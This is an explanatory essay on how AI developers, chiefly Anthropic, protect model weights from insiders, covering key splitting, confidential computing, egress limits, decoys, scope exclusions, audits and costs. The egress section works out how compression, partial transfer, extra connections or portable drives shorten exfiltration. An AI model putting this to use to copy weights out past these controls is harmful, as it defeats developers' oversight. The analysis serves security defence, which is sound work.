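A developer can also split the key so that no single person has it. One way is to pick a random number as the first share and subtract it from the key to get the second. If the key is 7,314 and the random number is 5,120, the second share is 2,194. Adding the two shares recovers the key. Real systems use far larger numbers and let them wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that neither share alone reveals anything about the key. Splitting the key would help with the "break glass" accounts that worried RAND.

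Neither measure protects the weights while the model is running, as confidential computing is meant to do. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A key server run by another team compares the hash with those of approved programs. If it matches one of them, the server sends the decryption key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside a sealed area of memory.

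The administrator can still restart the machine or unplug it. If he loads his own program to write the weights to a disk, its hash will be wrong and the key server won't release the key. The people who approve programs therefore become as powerful as he used to be, so he can't be the only approver. An approved program with a serious fault could also leak the weights.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February 2026 the company was considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. By April it had chosen two other security projects instead. Anthropic may be using confidential computing for some purposes, but full adoption was evidently still an open question.

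### Limits on data leaving the network

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the protected network where the weights are stored. It exploits the size of the files. As an illustration, take a model with a trillion weights that fills 2 terabytes. At 100 megabytes a second, sending it takes

(2 × 10¹²) ÷ 10⁸ = 20,000 seconds ≈ 5.6 hours.

At 1 megabyte a second it takes

(2 × 10¹²) ÷ 10⁶ = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days.

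In the first case the thief can finish overnight. In the second, the security staff have more than three weeks to notice.

This assumes that the thief sends the whole model at full size, uses the entire allowance without a break and has only one connection out of the network. Shrinking each weight to four bits first would cut the time from 23 days to less than six. Sending a quarter of the weights at four bits each, which RAND thought might be enough for dangerous capabilities, would take about 35 hours. Two connections with separate limits would halve any of these times, so a single limit has to cover all data leaving the network.

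The limit also has to be high enough to serve customers. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes of text, so 1 megabyte a second allows roughly 330 answers a second. A service that sends 10,000 answers a second needs 30 megabytes a second, and if a thief could send data out at the same rate unnoticed, taking the full 2 terabytes would take about 18 hours. The busiest services are therefore the hardest to protect this way, unless the developer limits each server separately and checks that only text leaves it.

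Removable media bypass a network limit. A portable drive that writes 500 megabytes a second could take the 2 terabytes in just over an hour. Snowden carried his files out of the building, so a limit on outgoing network traffic would not have stopped him. A data centre also needs locked racks, disabled ports and a record of every disk that leaves.

Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary" in May 2025 and considered them more experimental than its other measures. It hoped eventually to make the limits so low that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. Setting the limits was already useful because it made the company find out what data was leaving its systems and where it was going, an exercise that would also have helped the NSA in Hawaii.

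### What Anthropic says it has in place

Anthropic has described its controls in some detail, but they may not be typical of the industry. Some developers have made no public security commitments.

Anthropic introduced the controls with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. It designed the standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 was such a model, but could not rule it out.

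The security part of the standard involved more than 100 new controls. One is a list of approved programs, which keeps other software from running on staff computers. Such a list would have blocked a web crawler Snowden had brought in or written himself, if he used one, but not wget or DownThemAll, because the NSA had approved both.

Decoys may work better against Snowden's kind of copying. The 2024 plans included planting fake model weights on the company's systems, and the 2025 report lists decoys among its monitoring measures. Nobody should need to open a fake model for work, so an alert about one is much easier to interpret than an alert about a large transfer. But an infrastructure engineer who has to move everything on a server might copy a decoy innocently, and one who helped set up the decoys would know to avoid them.

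The 2024 plans also called for regular sweeps of the offices for surveillance devices. The sweeps would help against a hidden recorder like the one OpenAI found in its conference room in September 2026.

Anthropic published a newer account of its controls in August 2026 in its second Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers of its models. The 186-page report lists ten controls on the model weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a computer security blogger's reading of it. They still include egress limits, two-person approval, approved software and security keys. Privileged access to cloud systems requires reauthentication every hour, and the network rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. The company also restricts where in the cloud staff can store data.

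At least six of the ten controls have caveats, but Anthropic removed them from the public version and didn't say which controls they apply to. A company has good reason not to publish its security weaknesses, but the omission means readers can't tell whether, for example, two-person approval covers every engineer or has many exceptions. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as work it still had to do.

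### The people the standard leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders but excludes "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic distinguishes the two by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has no permanent or temporary access to the systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has such access or can request it.

Under this definition, the standard doesn't cover the threat from infrastructure engineers, whose jobs most resemble Snowden's at Dell, even if they know no more about hacking than he needed to. It does cover the threat from a sales employee who borrows an engineer's security key.

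This exclusion was new in May 2025. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for a foreign government or under pressure from one. On May 14 it changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a "minor revision", but it removed the hardest insider threat from the standard, which Anthropic activated for the first time later that month.

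Anthropic did give a reason for excluding both governments that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with comparable resources. It expected further testing to confirm that its models would add little to the harm these governments and groups could already do. That reason doesn't apply to an engineer who posts the weights online, because anyone could then use them.

The practical reason seems to be that Anthropic doesn't yet know how to do better. According to ai.rud.is, sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in August 2026, along with governments using previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no leading developer, including itself, currently met that higher standard. It expected the problem to get harder, partly because it was closing off easier ways to get at a model's abilities, which made stealing the weights more attractive.

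Anthropic still restricts these employees, even though they are out of scope. An engineer needs a second person's approval, and monitoring records what he does, but Anthropic doesn't claim that these measures would stop him.

Critics have questioned whether Anthropic meets even the narrower standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the standard covers corporate espionage teams, and argues that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A cloud company's staff can physically reach the machines that run its customers' models. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access. These would help against a rogue employee, but much less against a team acting with the cloud company's support, since the company runs the controls. The objection is serious for any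 developer that rents its computers, though the public evidence can't settle whether Anthropic meets its standard.

### Plans, goals and recommendations

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Earlier versions firmly committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

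Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its strictest passage on insiders is among the industry recommendations and applies once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. A developer should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use its models to make catastrophic harm much easier to cause. The restrictions would apply to contractors, the most privileged engineers, and even the chief executive.

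The NSA never published a rule that broad. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, because a developer that stopped to improve its protections might fall behind less careful ones. Its own, more modest plan for the same stage is to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders", both human and AI.

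The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the February version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". This is nearly right about insiders. Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, which leave out sophisticated insiders, and to reporting noteworthy departures from the practices it describes. It has only goals for anything stronger.

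In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to make substantial progress on the central records by January 1, 2027, and to have made most of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres, which network limits can't provide, to that list because it is building more of its own data centres.

Anthropic has also experimented with protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, whom RAND's highest security level is meant to stop. It built a small prototype of its main systems under extreme security, including isolated networks, to see how much this would slow work. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had tried real tasks in the prototype and begun adding some of the necessary controls to its live systems, and it planned to run some models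 in isolated environments soon. It had done little on the matching physical controls, so the prototype can't show how well the full set of controls would stop somebody with a portable drive.

Anthropic's February list also included the idea of having its own researchers use models only through a programming interface (API), even for training. Most people who use a model already do so through an API. Extending this to researchers would remove most of the reasons for giving people access to the weights, but Anthropic did not choose it as one of its two projects in April.

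Restricting people to an API protects a model's weights but doesn't necessarily prevent misuse of the model. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors working for Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers got hold of an API key through a security hole in a platform for gathering data. For about two weeks they could use several models with it, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody obtained the weights. Many people can have this kind of access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models at roughly 50,000, whereas RAND would let 20 people copy the weights. Outside suppliers vetted the people on Anthropic's platforms.

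### Who checks from outside

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that outside auditors had examined an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It did not name the auditors or publish their findings. It also holds several general security certificates, which required separate audits, and pays outside specialists to attack its systems. These checks are useful, but a general certificate mostly shows that a company manages security in an orderly way, not whether one of its engineers could copy a model.

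METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic covered the security of model weights elsewhere in the report, so METR's review provides no evidence about administrators' access.

The current policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party will check whether the company followed its main procedures, but not how well they worked. Independent experts will also review a nearly unredacted Risk Report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can ask for a review in other cases. These experts could read the missing caveats about the ten controls. But they would be assessing a document, and the policy does not require them to inspect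 machine rooms, where the Pentagon's auditors found unlocked server racks at the NSA.

Outside checks may soon become more common. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Both deadlines come from a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

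None of these steps is specifically about insiders. "Internal controls" could easily include limits on who can open the weights, but could mean little more than procedures for testing and approving models. Until the standards are published, the accord can't be counted as a restriction on administrators. If the auditors start a month before then, they will begin without an agreed list of what to check.

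### What the safeguards cost

Approvals take time. Suppose 200 researchers each make two requests a week and wait 15 minutes for each. They lose

200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hours

a week, the working time of two and a half people. A company can bear that. A delay during an emergency is more expensive. If 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each stand idle while an engineer looks for someone to approve a repair at night, every hour costs $20,000. Developers therefore want emergency exceptions, which are also what a thief would look for.

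Anthropic reported that its stricter rules for changing code did not slow its engineers much, partly because Claude helps review routine changes, but it published no measurements. It measured how much its high-security prototype reduced productivity but hasn't published the results. Its doubts about isolated networks suggest that it expected a large reduction. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or related jobs, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range it had expected to need.

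An API for researchers also limits what they can do, because it has to support every operation in advance and research often involves trying something nobody planned for. A researcher who wants to change how one layer of the model works has to wait until someone adds that function, or ask for the weights.

Staff also lose privacy. The central records Anthropic is building would cover its critical development work, and the company has considered continuous vetting of people in high-risk jobs. An AI system that searches such records will accuse innocent people. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and the system correctly judges 99 percent of people of either kind. It will probably flag the thief, along with about

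1,999 × 0.01 ≈ 20

others. Anyone it flags has less than a 5 percent chance of being the thief, so the company needs investigators who don't treat an alert as proof. It also has to decide who administers the records, because that person may be able to read about everyone else and delete the entries about himself.

Close monitoring may also discourage employees from raising concerns. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and doesn't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. This gives an employee who objects to the company's conduct an alternative to copying its files, but he may not trust an anonymous channel if he thinks the company records everything he does on its computers.
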